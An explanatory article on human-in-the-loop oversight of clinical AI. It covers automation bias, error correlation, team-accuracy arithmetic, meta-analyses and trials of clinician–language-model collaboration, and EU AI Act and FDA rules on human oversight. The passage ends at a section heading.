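# Human Error and Uncertainty in Human-in-the-Loop AI for Clinical and Other Safety-Critical Decisions

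## What a human in the loop is expected to do

A human in the loop is a person who makes, approves or can overrule a decision that an AI system helps to produce. In medicine, that system is usually clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians predictions, alerts or recommendations about individual patients. Pilots supervising an autopilot and drivers supervising a self-steering car have similar roles. Developers, hospitals and regulators often accept such systems on the understanding that a person will keep the system's output from causing harm. Whether the person lowers the risk is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the person's role and how people tend to perform it.

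A radiologist reading a chest X-ray might see, next to the image, a probability of 0.2 that the lung contains a lesion, estimated by a model trained on earlier X-rays. She looks at both and dictates her report. The hospital expects her to use anything relevant she knows that the model doesn't, such as that the patient coughed up blood last week. It also expects her to catch the model's errors, such as a low score for a real lesion or a high score for a harmless shadow. Finally, it expects her to sign the report, so that someone is accountable for it.

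A person can do one of these jobs without doing the others. A hospital can have a qualified person sign and take responsibility for every report and still catch none of the model's mistakes. To catch one, she must be right when the model is wrong and trust her own reading enough to act on it. Her extra knowledge about the patient helps only if the workflow lets her add it.

### Ways of sharing the decision

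In the X-ray case, the radiologist makes the final decision with the model's advice, so a model error reaches the patient only if she accepts it. Designers can still vary much of the setup, including whether she sees the model's number before or after committing to her own reading.

In another arrangement, the radiologist corrects the intermediate findings that the model uses to make its prediction. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studies models that work in two steps. One part of the network, g, turns the image x into a list of findings, or concepts, that a person can understand, such as "lesion present", "fracture present" or "fluid in the lung". Another part, f, turns those concepts into the final prediction, f(g(x)). If the model has "lesion present" at 0.2 and the radiologist can plainly see a lesion, she replaces the 0.2 with a 1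 and the model recomputes the prediction. This correction, called a concept intervention, gives her a precise way to add what she knows, but she no longer has the final say in the same way, because f produces the answer from her value and all the findings she left alone.

The hospital can also divide the cases with a deferral rule, under which the system reads the films it can handle and passes the rest to a radiologist. The radiologist then reads fewer films and can spend more time on each. But nobody checks the films the system keeps, so a mistake the model makes with high confidence goes uncorrected.

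Finally, a person can supervise a system that is already running and step in when something looks wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses common names for three degrees of distance from the system: a human "in the loop" approves each decision (a narrower use of the phrase than usual), a human "on the loop" monitors and handles exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews performance in aggregate. Approving every decision turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring relies on vigilance, which decays. Aggregate review can cover very many decisions, but the reviewer is late to discover harm to an individual. The same text recommends layering the three positions according to the stakes, with case-by-case approval for decisions that are high-value or affect vulnerable people.

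A further difficulty with supervision is what researchers call the irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that as a system becomes more capable, it becomes harder for a person to intervene reliably, because the cases that most need a person are rare events and situations that call for deep familiarity and skill. A supervisor who has had little to do for months has had little practice with such cases. If this is right, improving the system may weaken the human safeguard.

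### Counting the mistakes

Two figures describe the errors of a reader, human or machine. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears.

Suppose 100 patients have a chest X-ray and 10 of them have a lesion. A model flags 9 of the 10, so its sensitivity is 90%. It clears 81 of the other 90, so its specificity is also 90%. The model therefore makes 10 mistakes (one missed lesion and nine false alarms), and half of its 18 flags are wrong. A radiologist then reviews the 18 flagged X-rays. She dismisses six of the nine false alarms, but also mistakenly dismisses one real lesion. The total falls from 10 mistakes to 5, and specificity rises to 87 out of 90, or about 97%. But sensitivity drops to 80%, because two patients go home with an unreported lesion instead of one.

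Whether her review lowered the risk depends on how much worse a missed lesion is than a false alarm. If a missed lesion counts as much as w false alarms, the total harm is w + 9 for the model alone and 2w + 3 for the model with her review, so the review reduces harm only if w is below 6. Most people would consider a missed cancer much worse than six unnecessary follow-up scans. On that view, her review made things worse even though it halved the number of errors.

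The obvious remedy is to have her read all 100 films, including those the model cleared. How much this helps depends on whether she and the model miss the same lesions. Say that each of them, working alone, misses one lesion in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same lesion only one time in a hundred, which is a very good safety net. If the same faint lesions defeat both of them, they will still miss one in ten together, and the second reader has added nothing. Real pairs presumably fall somewhere in between. And the figure of one in a hundred takes for granted that she searches a film just as hard after the model has marked it clear. (It also takes for granted that somebody knows where the lesions are. Researchers score readers against a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct, and in medicine that answer is often another expert's judgement.)

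In the large literature on clinicians working with models, the team often performs worse than the better of the two would alone.

### Error and doubt

Human error takes several forms, and a safeguard against one may not prevent another. A slip is a failure to do what one intended, as when a radiologist sees a lesion on the left but dictates "right". If she mistakes a nipple shadow for a nodule and reports it, she has done what she intended, but her belief is wrong. A confirmation box may catch the slip, but it won't catch the mistaken belief because she will confirm what she believes.

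Misplaced trust is an error about the model. A person can over-rely on the model by following wrong advice or under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice, perhaps because the last five alarms were false. Much over-reliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. Experimenters have measured automation bias in clinicians by deliberately mixing wrong advice with correct advice.

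Uncertainty is different from error. A single biopsy cannot show that a radiologist was wrong to put the chance of a lesion at 60%. Judging her estimates requires checking, over many films, whether about six in ten of those she rates at 60% contain a lesion. This match between stated confidence and actual frequency is called calibration. A person can be confident and wrong or hesitant and right, but a form that records only "lesion" or "no lesion" does not show how confident they were.

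Doubt also has different sources. Some of it is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. A junior doctor may not know what an unusual infection looks like on film, but a senior colleague could quickly settle the matter. The rest is aleatoric uncertainty, which Collins and colleagues describe as the product of potentially inevitable randomness. Hidden information has much the same effect on a reader who has only one image. Collins and colleagues give the example of a person who has to describe a bird whose tail is out of view. In radiology, the hidden part might be a patch of lung behind the heart. Even an expert cannot see it in that image, though a CT scan might show it. A second opinion therefore helps when the reader lacks knowledge, but only a further test helps when the structure is hidden.

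### The oracle assumption

Collins and colleagues point out that designers of correctable models typically assume the person correcting the model is always right and always confident, an "oracle" whose value should always override the model's.

The oracle assumption is appealing partly because it lets researchers test a system without recruiting clinicians, using the dataset's own labels as the corrections. The rule for combining human and machine is also simple, because the human value replaces the model's and nobody has to decide how much weight to give it. Every correction brings the findings closer to the recorded truth, and the safety argument becomes simpler too. In the example of the 100 patients, an oracle who reviewed the 18 flags would remove all nine false alarms and keep all nine lesions, reducing the number of mistakes from 10 to 1. If she read the other films as well, there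 would be none. The imperfect radiologist left 5 mistakes, with more missed lesions than before the review.

The assumption also limits what a clinician can express. If the interface takes only a 0 or a 1, a radiologist who thinks a lesion is slightly more likely than not has to enter a 1, and the model will treat her hunch as a certainty. The models that Collins and colleagues studied already represent each finding as a probability, so she could in principle enter 0.6 instead. The labels that stand in for the oracle can also be uncertain. CheXpert, a widely used set of chest X-rays, marks some findings as uncertain. Collins and colleagues note that this mark does not distinguish a human reader's doubt from doubt that arose when the labels were extracted.

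### What the law asks of the person

Regulators do not assume, at least on paper, that the human in the loop is always right. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated version of 27 July 2026). Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias, particularly where the system gives recommendations for a human decision.

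Article 14's requirement of awareness of automation bias is unusual in a statute, but modest. A radiologist who knows about the bias can still search less carefully on films the model has cleared. The article sets no error rate for the person and the system together, and no test of whether the oversight works. It does require at least two competent people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control, but it has no such rule for medical scans.

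None of this binds high-risk systems yet. The rules were due to apply to them from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the sectoral laws in Annex I. Medical devices are in the later group. Lawyers had disputed whether the high-risk rules covered them at all, but according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the 2026 agreement settled that they do. Manufacturers may also keep selling a type and model that was on the market before the Act's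 cut-off date, without new obligations, as long as they don't change its design.

How much of Article 14 will apply to the radiologist's software is still undecided. A new paragraph, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows limits on the application of Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal or better protection, and requires the Commission to adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes a separate, more drastic Commission proposal to move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, where only a small part of the Act applies. The July law moved only machinery to that section.

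American law gives the human a different role. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but Congress has exempted some decision support software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, explains the four criteria for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information, such as records and published guidelines. It must also support a professional's decision without directing it, and let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

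The model in the X-ray example fails the first criterion, so it remains a device however carefully the radiologist checks its output. FDA gives a similar pair of examples. It does not intend to enforce the device requirements if software drafts a summary and a diagnostic recommendation from findings that a radiologist has already made, and she reviews and finalises the draft. It does intend to enforce them if the software derives the findings from the image.

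The fourth criterion gives the human check legal weight. FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what inputs it needs, how they built and validated the algorithm, and which patients' data they used. The output should also tell the clinician what is unknown about the case, such as a missing test result, without giving too much detail. FDA defines automation bias as over-reliance on a suggestion from an automated system, and separates errors of commission (following incorrect advice) from errors of omission (failing to act because the system gave no prompt). It says the bias grows when action is urgent, because there is too little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the criterion. A program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from blood pressure, smoking history and similar data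 can fall outside the device requirements, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has still not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

The test requires that clinicians have the opportunity to review, but not that they use it. On whether they do, FDA says only that some developers may need to run usability tests. This matters more in the United States than in the EU, where human oversight is one of several requirements for a high-risk system. Under the US rules, a clinician's ability to check the software is part of the reason for leaving it outside device regulation, so if she doesn't check it, there may be no regulator's review to fall back on.

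Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment of general-purpose AI written with guidance from more than 100 experts, that keeping a human in the loop is often impractical, that human bias and error can compound, and that people are prone to automation bias. The risk of compounding errors deserves more attention than it usually gets. A model that learned from radiologists' labels has also learned some of their blind spots, and a radiologist with the same training may then check its output. Her misses and the model's would overlap, and the combined miss rate would rise from one in a hundred back towards one in ten.

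## When a clinician and a model together do worse than the better of the two

Suppose a radiologist reads films with a model's advice and has the final say. Three numbers determine how often the pair gets the answer right. Let a be the model's accuracy, the share of cases in which its answer is correct. Let u be the chance that the final answer is right when the model is right, and v the chance that it is right when the model is wrong. Then

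team accuracy = a·u + (1 − a)·v

In a hypothetical case, a model is right on 90% of cases (a = 0.90) and a radiologist working alone is right on 80%. With the model's advice, she is right on 95% of the cases the model gets right (u = 0.95) and 40% of the cases it gets wrong (v = 0.40). The team's accuracy is then (0.90 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.40) = 0.895. This is 9.5 percentage points higher than the radiologist's accuracy alone, but 0.5 points lower than the model's. Researchers call the gain over the human alone "augmentation". They use "synergy" only when a team beats both the human alone and the model alone, which this team does not.

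Over 1,000 cases, the model gets 900 right and she spoils 45 of them. It gets 100 wrong and she rescues 40. The team beats the model only if the rescues outnumber the spoiled answers:

(1 − a)·v > a·(1 − u), or equally v / (1 − u) > a / (1 − a)

For a model that is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 9, so she has to be more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 95% accuracy it is 19, and if she still spoils one right answer in twenty, she would have to fix more than 95% of the wrong ones. The same radiologist, with the same u and v, would raise the accuracy of a model that is right 85% of the time to 86.75%. So after a software update that makes the model more accurate, her changes can lower accuracy instead of raising it, even if she works exactly as before.

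She can beat her own unaided reading much more easily. Suppose that alone she is right on 82% of the films the model gets right and 62% of those it gets wrong, or 80% overall. The model's advice raises the first figure to 95% and lowers the second to 40%. Per 1,000 films, she gains 117 right answers and loses 22. Her overall accuracy improves a lot, but she catches fewer of the model's mistakes, and catching them is the main reason the hospital wanted a human. To detect this change, a study has to record her answer before she sees the model's. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) derives formal conditions for synergy and examines them against seven clinical data sets of this kind, including endoscopy assessments by 274 medical professionals.

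### Errors that fall on the same cases

The radiologist can rescue a case only if she knows something the model missed. If she and the model each err on a share p of cases, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they always fall on the same cases), both err on a share

p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

If the clinician and the model each err with probability p = 0.10 and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in one case in a hundred, as in the earlier X-ray example. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both are wrong rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

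This puts an upper limit on v. If a radiologist and a model are each right 90% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the radiologist reading alone would also be wrong on 55% of the model's errors. Her v therefore cannot exceed 0.45 unless the model's output prompts her to see something she would otherwise have missed. When u is 0.95, a v of 0.45 is exactly the break-even point, so the two together would at best be as accurate as either one alone.

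Software engineers found decades ago that independently written programs can fail on the same inputs. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had given a theoretical reason to expect this: some inputs are harder than others, even for programs that have nothing else in common. The paper also cites a study of screening mammograms in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI.

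One proposal is for each hospital to measure how much a language model's errors overlap with its clinicians' errors before adopting the model. A clinician records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer, and the hospital runs a frozen version of the model on the same information. Evaluators score both against the reference standard and sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the model wrong, only the clinician wrong, and both wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this overlap, because two models can each be 90% accurate even if one fails on the same cases as the clinicians and the other catches the clinicians' errors.

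In a worked example from Amoei and colleagues, a site audits 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so the observed 1.5% is 2.1 times the expected rate. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.10, which shows that a correlation that looks negligible can double the number of cases both get wrong. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, refusing a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independence, with a tighter limit for cases in which an error would cause serious harm.

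The idea is good, but the test is hard to pass. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair whose errors are independent would pass in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts adjudicate 20,000 cases. The threshold also measures independence, and a pair can be useful without meeting it. In the worked example, the pair would fail even though the clinician, working alone, was right on 60 of the model's 75 errors and so had many chances to correct it. Amoei and colleagues call the framework conceptual and know of no published four-way count for a hospital's own clinicians and cases. They would also repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, because an offline comparison shows only how many errors people could catch.

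When the clinician and the model disagree, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to another clinician. Some evidence suggests that such cases are worth reviewing. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, medical experts diagnosed 200 cases, and a fine-tuned language model called ConfiDx disagreed with them on 42. The experts were wrong in 28 of those 42 cases, but in only 10 of the 158 on which the model agreed, so disagreement was a strong sign of expert error. Yet giving experts the model's help barely changed their diagnostic accuracy, although it improved how well they explained their diagnoses and recognised uncertainty.

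### The experiments up to mid-2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined how well real human-AI teams perform in a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Each experiment had to report how well the human performed alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many of the tasks were not medical. To compare results on different scales, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

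On average, the combination did slightly worse than whichever party did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but clearly better than the human alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). The average experiment therefore showed augmentation but no synergy, as in the radiologist example above.

The average combines two opposite effects. The combination beat both humans and AI when humans were the better of the two (g = +0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection shows both patterns on different tasks, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI of the same accuracy. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. The formula implies that people corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors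 on the bird photographs, and changed at least four of its right answers to wrong ones in every hundred hotel reviews.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but their data cannot confirm this hypothesis. Part of the pattern could simply come from people giving too much weight to their own opinions, which keeps their scores close to what they would get unaided. That does no harm when the person is better than the model, but a lot of harm when the model is better. However, this overweighting wouldn't explain the team's nine-point gain on the bird task.

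The effect also depended on the type of task. When people chose among fixed options, as in most diagnosis, g was −0.27, compared with +0.19 when they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on open-ended tasks was based on only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two types of task was.

Neither showing the AI's confidence nor showing an explanation made a significant difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to put less effort into both. This goes slightly further than the result supports, because the experiments varied greatly and, as they acknowledge, the sample was too small to detect interactions between such features. A confidence display might help with one sort of model and do harm with another, and the effects would cancel out in the average. Vaccaro and colleagues see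 more promise in giving the human and the AI the subtasks each does better, but only three experiments assigned subtasks in advance. Those gave g = 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

The analysis has other limits. Participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers, and one study might measure accuracy on 500 images and another on 15. Most researchers built their own platforms and tasks, which may not resemble the way anyone uses AI at work. The analysis also required scores for the human alone and the AI alone, so it left out tasks that neither can do without the other. Nearly all the variation between results (97.7% for synergy) came from something other than sampling error, and much of it remains unexplained. The synergy result showed no sign of publication bias, but the augmentation result did, so its estimate of 0.64 is probably too high.

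The search also ended in mid-2023, only months after ChatGPT's release, so few of these experiments can have used the kind of language model that doctors now consult. The figures describe older systems, far weaker than current ones. The arithmetic still applies, though, and it suggests that stronger models make synergy harder to reach.

### Clinical reviews since then

Later medical studies have had similar results. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 empirical studies in clinical settings and concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the team rarely achieves "full complementarity", which this section calls synergy. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the model's output together than when they made a judgement before seeing the output.

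Most of the later reviews measure only augmentation. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that physicians with a language model did better than those without one (g = 0.20, 0.12 to 0.29). This effect is less than a third of the augmentation in the older and broader collection.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria, and each of their main results is based on two or three studies. Combined scores for diagnosis and management rose by 4.88 percentage points, but the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would plausibly fall, ran from −32 to +41 points. That is too wide to predict the effect at a particular hospital. The AI improved the quality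 of clinical documentation, although roughly 26% to 36% of the output contained factual errors. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians working with it did not always do better than the AI did by itself.

The most restrictive review, *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026), included only randomised trials comparing AI support with standard care. It found five, four of them on chest imaging. The pooled standardised difference, a measure much like g, was 0.182, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero (0.003 to 0.362). Without the trial that had the largest effect, it falls to 0.143 and is no longer significant. The pooled figure also needs caution because the review reports an average of 0.381 for four of the trials and 0.022 for the fifth, which had 58 participants, and a trial that small could hardly lower the overall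 average to 0.182.

Adding a model probably improves on the clinician alone in many settings, but the gain is smaller and less certain in medicine than the older general figure suggests, and some trials find none. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors using Prof. Valmed, a language model with European clearance for medical diagnosis, worked faster but no more accurately.

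### Trials that put the model to better use

Much of the recent work responds to a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In the trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with conventional resources only. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it. Access to the model therefore helped the physicians very little, even though the model alone scored 16 points above the group without it.

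Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused those cases but changed how the clinician and the model worked together. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the clinician, then to list where the two agreed and disagreed and to criticise each proposed diagnosis. Of the 70 physicians who took part, 27 saw the model's analysis first and 43 answered on their own before consulting it. Graders marked each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from.

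Both arrangements improved physicians' scores. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who used it as a second opinion averaged 82%. The baseline was 75%, the second group's average before they saw the model. The worst performances also became rarer, which may matter more for patient safety than the average. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the second-opinion group's scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

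The model alone averaged 87% according to the detailed results and 90% according to the abstract, with a median of 89.5%. Neither team's score differed significantly from the model's. That is better than Goh and colleagues' result, but it doesn't show that the teams matched the model. The researchers scored only 30 of the model's own answers, so they could easily have missed a gap of several points.

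Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the improvement over the earlier trial, and it probably explains part of it. But practice may also have contributed, since only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in 2024. The second-opinion group also went over each case again, which may help even without a model. All the cases were written summaries, in which someone else had already taken the history and chosen the tests.

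The trial also shows how easily a second reader can stop being independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the model went first. This rose to 48% when the clinician's answers were already in the conversation, even though the researchers had told the model to disregard them. Amoei and colleagues cite this result when they advise hospitals to keep the two judgements independent, and they want clinicians to record theirs before seeing the model's.

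That advice is in some tension with the scores. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first, and Liu and colleagues also found larger gains when clinicians did not have to commit to an answer first. The formula suggests why there may be a case for either order. Seeing the model's answer early plausibly raises u, because the clinician accepts more of the model's right answers, and lowers v, because she accepts more of its wrong ones. With a 90% model, a one-point rise in u offsets a nine-point fall in v, so average accuracy will favour showing the answer early, even if the clinician then catches fewer of the model's errors.

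*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a team can lose through a low u. The trial tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult cases. A correct diagnosis was among the top three in 37.2% of answers without AI and 57.5% of answers with suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. Bad advice did almost no damage. Only one of 69 initially right answers turned wrong after a wrong suggestion. The loss came from good advice that participants didn't take. In 93 of the 178 instances where the participant was wrong and the suggestion was right, the final answer was still wrong.

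One small trial did find synergy. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), 68 medical students diagnosed three written cases. Students with GPT-4o named the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it and 71.6% for GPT-4o alone. The published counts supply the values for the formula. The model was right in 73 of 102 attempts, and the students ended up right in 65 of those (u = 0.89). By subtraction, they were right in 14 of the 29 attempts in which the model was wrong (v = 0.48). Compared with the model alone, the students gained 14 correct answers and lost 8, a net gain of 6.

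The students using GPT-4o beat the model alone only because of one of the three cases, a young woman with rheumatoid arthritis. The model diagnosed her correctly in 6 of 34 attempts, usually suggesting the juvenile form of the disease instead. Of the 34 students, 25 had the right diagnosis before consulting the model and only 18 did afterward, so it made them worse even on this case. On the other two cases together, the model was right in 67 of 68 attempts and the students using it in 61. With a different third case, the model alone might have done better overall than the students using it.

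### Combining answers without a conversation

*Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* (analytica-world, 2025) describes a study in which Nikolas Zöller and colleagues simulated groups of humans, groups of language models and mixed groups. They used over 40,000 diagnoses from medical professionals and five models, covering more than 2,100 written cases with known diagnoses. A group of models beat 85% of the individual human diagnosticians on average. The mixed groups were the most accurate, and adding a single model to a group of humans, or a single human to a group of models, improved accuracy substantially.

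This happened because people and models made different mistakes. When the models failed, a human often knew the answer. Amoei and colleagues note that, in the same data, the models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled human errors. This is good evidence that, on open-ended diagnosis, the overlap between human and model errors can be small enough to leave a lot of room for the two together to do better than either alone.

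The simulation combined answers that people and models had already given, so it doesn't show that a doctor working with a chatbot would do as well. No clinician had to decide whether to believe the model, and no model could repeat a clinician's guess. A hospital could try to copy that arrangement by collecting separate opinions and combining them by a fixed rule. It would need several opinions per patient to get the best results, and would have to accept that no single doctor makes the diagnosis. The study also used only text cases and covered diagnosis, not treatment.

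### Which comparison matters

Strong, Rogers and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers define effectiveness inconsistently. Evaluators can judge the same team a success or a failure depending on which baseline they choose.

If the law, professional ethics or safety rules out letting the model decide alone, a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool is choosing between a clinician with the model and a clinician without it, and doesn't need a model-only baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as the appropriate measure in such settings, and by that measure the team at 0.895 is a clear improvement on the radiologist at 0.80. The model's own score is still useful because it shows how much good advice clinicians aren't using, as it did in the kidney trial. It also matters if somebody later proposes letting the model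 decide some or all cases alone.

A missed cancer and a false alarm count equally towards accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a human who catches rare and very harmful mistakes may be worth keeping even if average accuracy falls somewhat. A study would have to grade errors by severity to find out.

A hospital that keeps a clinician in the loop specifically to catch the model's mistakes is making a claim about v, which neither augmentation nor synergy measures directly. The radiologist in the example performs far better with the model than alone, but she still fails to catch 60 of the model's 100 errors.

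## How wrong advice changes clinical decisions

Of the 100 cases the model got wrong in the earlier example, the radiologist read 62 correctly without seeing the model's answer, but only 40 when she saw it. So her chance of catching a model's mistake depends on both what she knows and how seeing an answer changes the way she works.

### How a suggestion displaces a reading

Advice can cut short the search for evidence. Without it, a radiologist searches the whole film, including the corners where lesions are easily missed. If software has already marked a shadow in the right lung, she may look less hard at the rest, which is the simplest form of automation bias. Advice may also change what she looks for. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a proposed diagnosis leads doctors to look for features that fit it. The paper points out that a doctor usually asks for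 a colleague's opinion after an initial look at the case, whereas software can give advice before it.

A clinician can also overlook nothing and still be pulled towards the advice. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Suppose a pathologist has to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, and would say 20% unaided. A model says 40%, and she settles on 30%. Researchers express the shift as the weight of advice:

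weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5

A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure. A weight of 0.5 can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates is often the best use of them, but it is a problem if she moves halfway towards a bad estimate as readily as towards a good one.

Disagreement also makes people doubt their own reading. If the radiologist sees no lesion and the model gives a probability of 0.9, either the model is wrong or she has missed something, and she knows how easily people miss faint lesions. Even if she also doubts the model, she may still accept wrong advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 health professionals, most of them nurses, read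 21 short cases with AI recommendations. They trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748).

Checking a model's output also takes effort. If a model is right on 95% of films, a radiologist has to check 20 of them, on average, to find one error. Some checks are easy, such as looking at the spot a model has marked on a mammogram. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, argues that checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as working out the diagnosis oneself. This could explain why AI support has helped more in detection tasks than in open-ended diagnosis, though Sánchez calls it a hypothesis.

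Wrong advice can mislead doctors whether they believe it comes from AI or from a colleague. Gaube and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Participants did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice, whichever label it carried. The radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as poorer, yet the label made no difference to their accuracy. A hospital therefore can't count on doctors' stated scepticism about AI to protect them from wrong advice. Software may differ from a colleague simply because it offers an opinion early and on every case.

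### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

The FDA guidance's distinction between errors of commission and errors of omission comes from aviation research. Skitka and colleagues (1999) had people carry out a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it sometimes followed a wrong recommendation even though other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it (commission). They also missed events that the computer did not announce (omission), and were worse at noticing these events than people who had no computer.

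A false alarm on a brain scan can lead to an error of commission. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless anatomical variation. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

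The most direct clinical evidence on omission errors comes from an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. The study is small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors. Even so, it casts doubt on the earlier second-reader calculation, which assumed that a radiologist searches a film just as carefully after the model has found nothing on it.

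Omissions are probably also harder to detect afterwards. A radiologist can examine a wrong mark and reject it, and the record shows whether she did. If she misses a cancer on an unmarked film, the record shows only that her reading matched the model's output.

### Two measures of reliance

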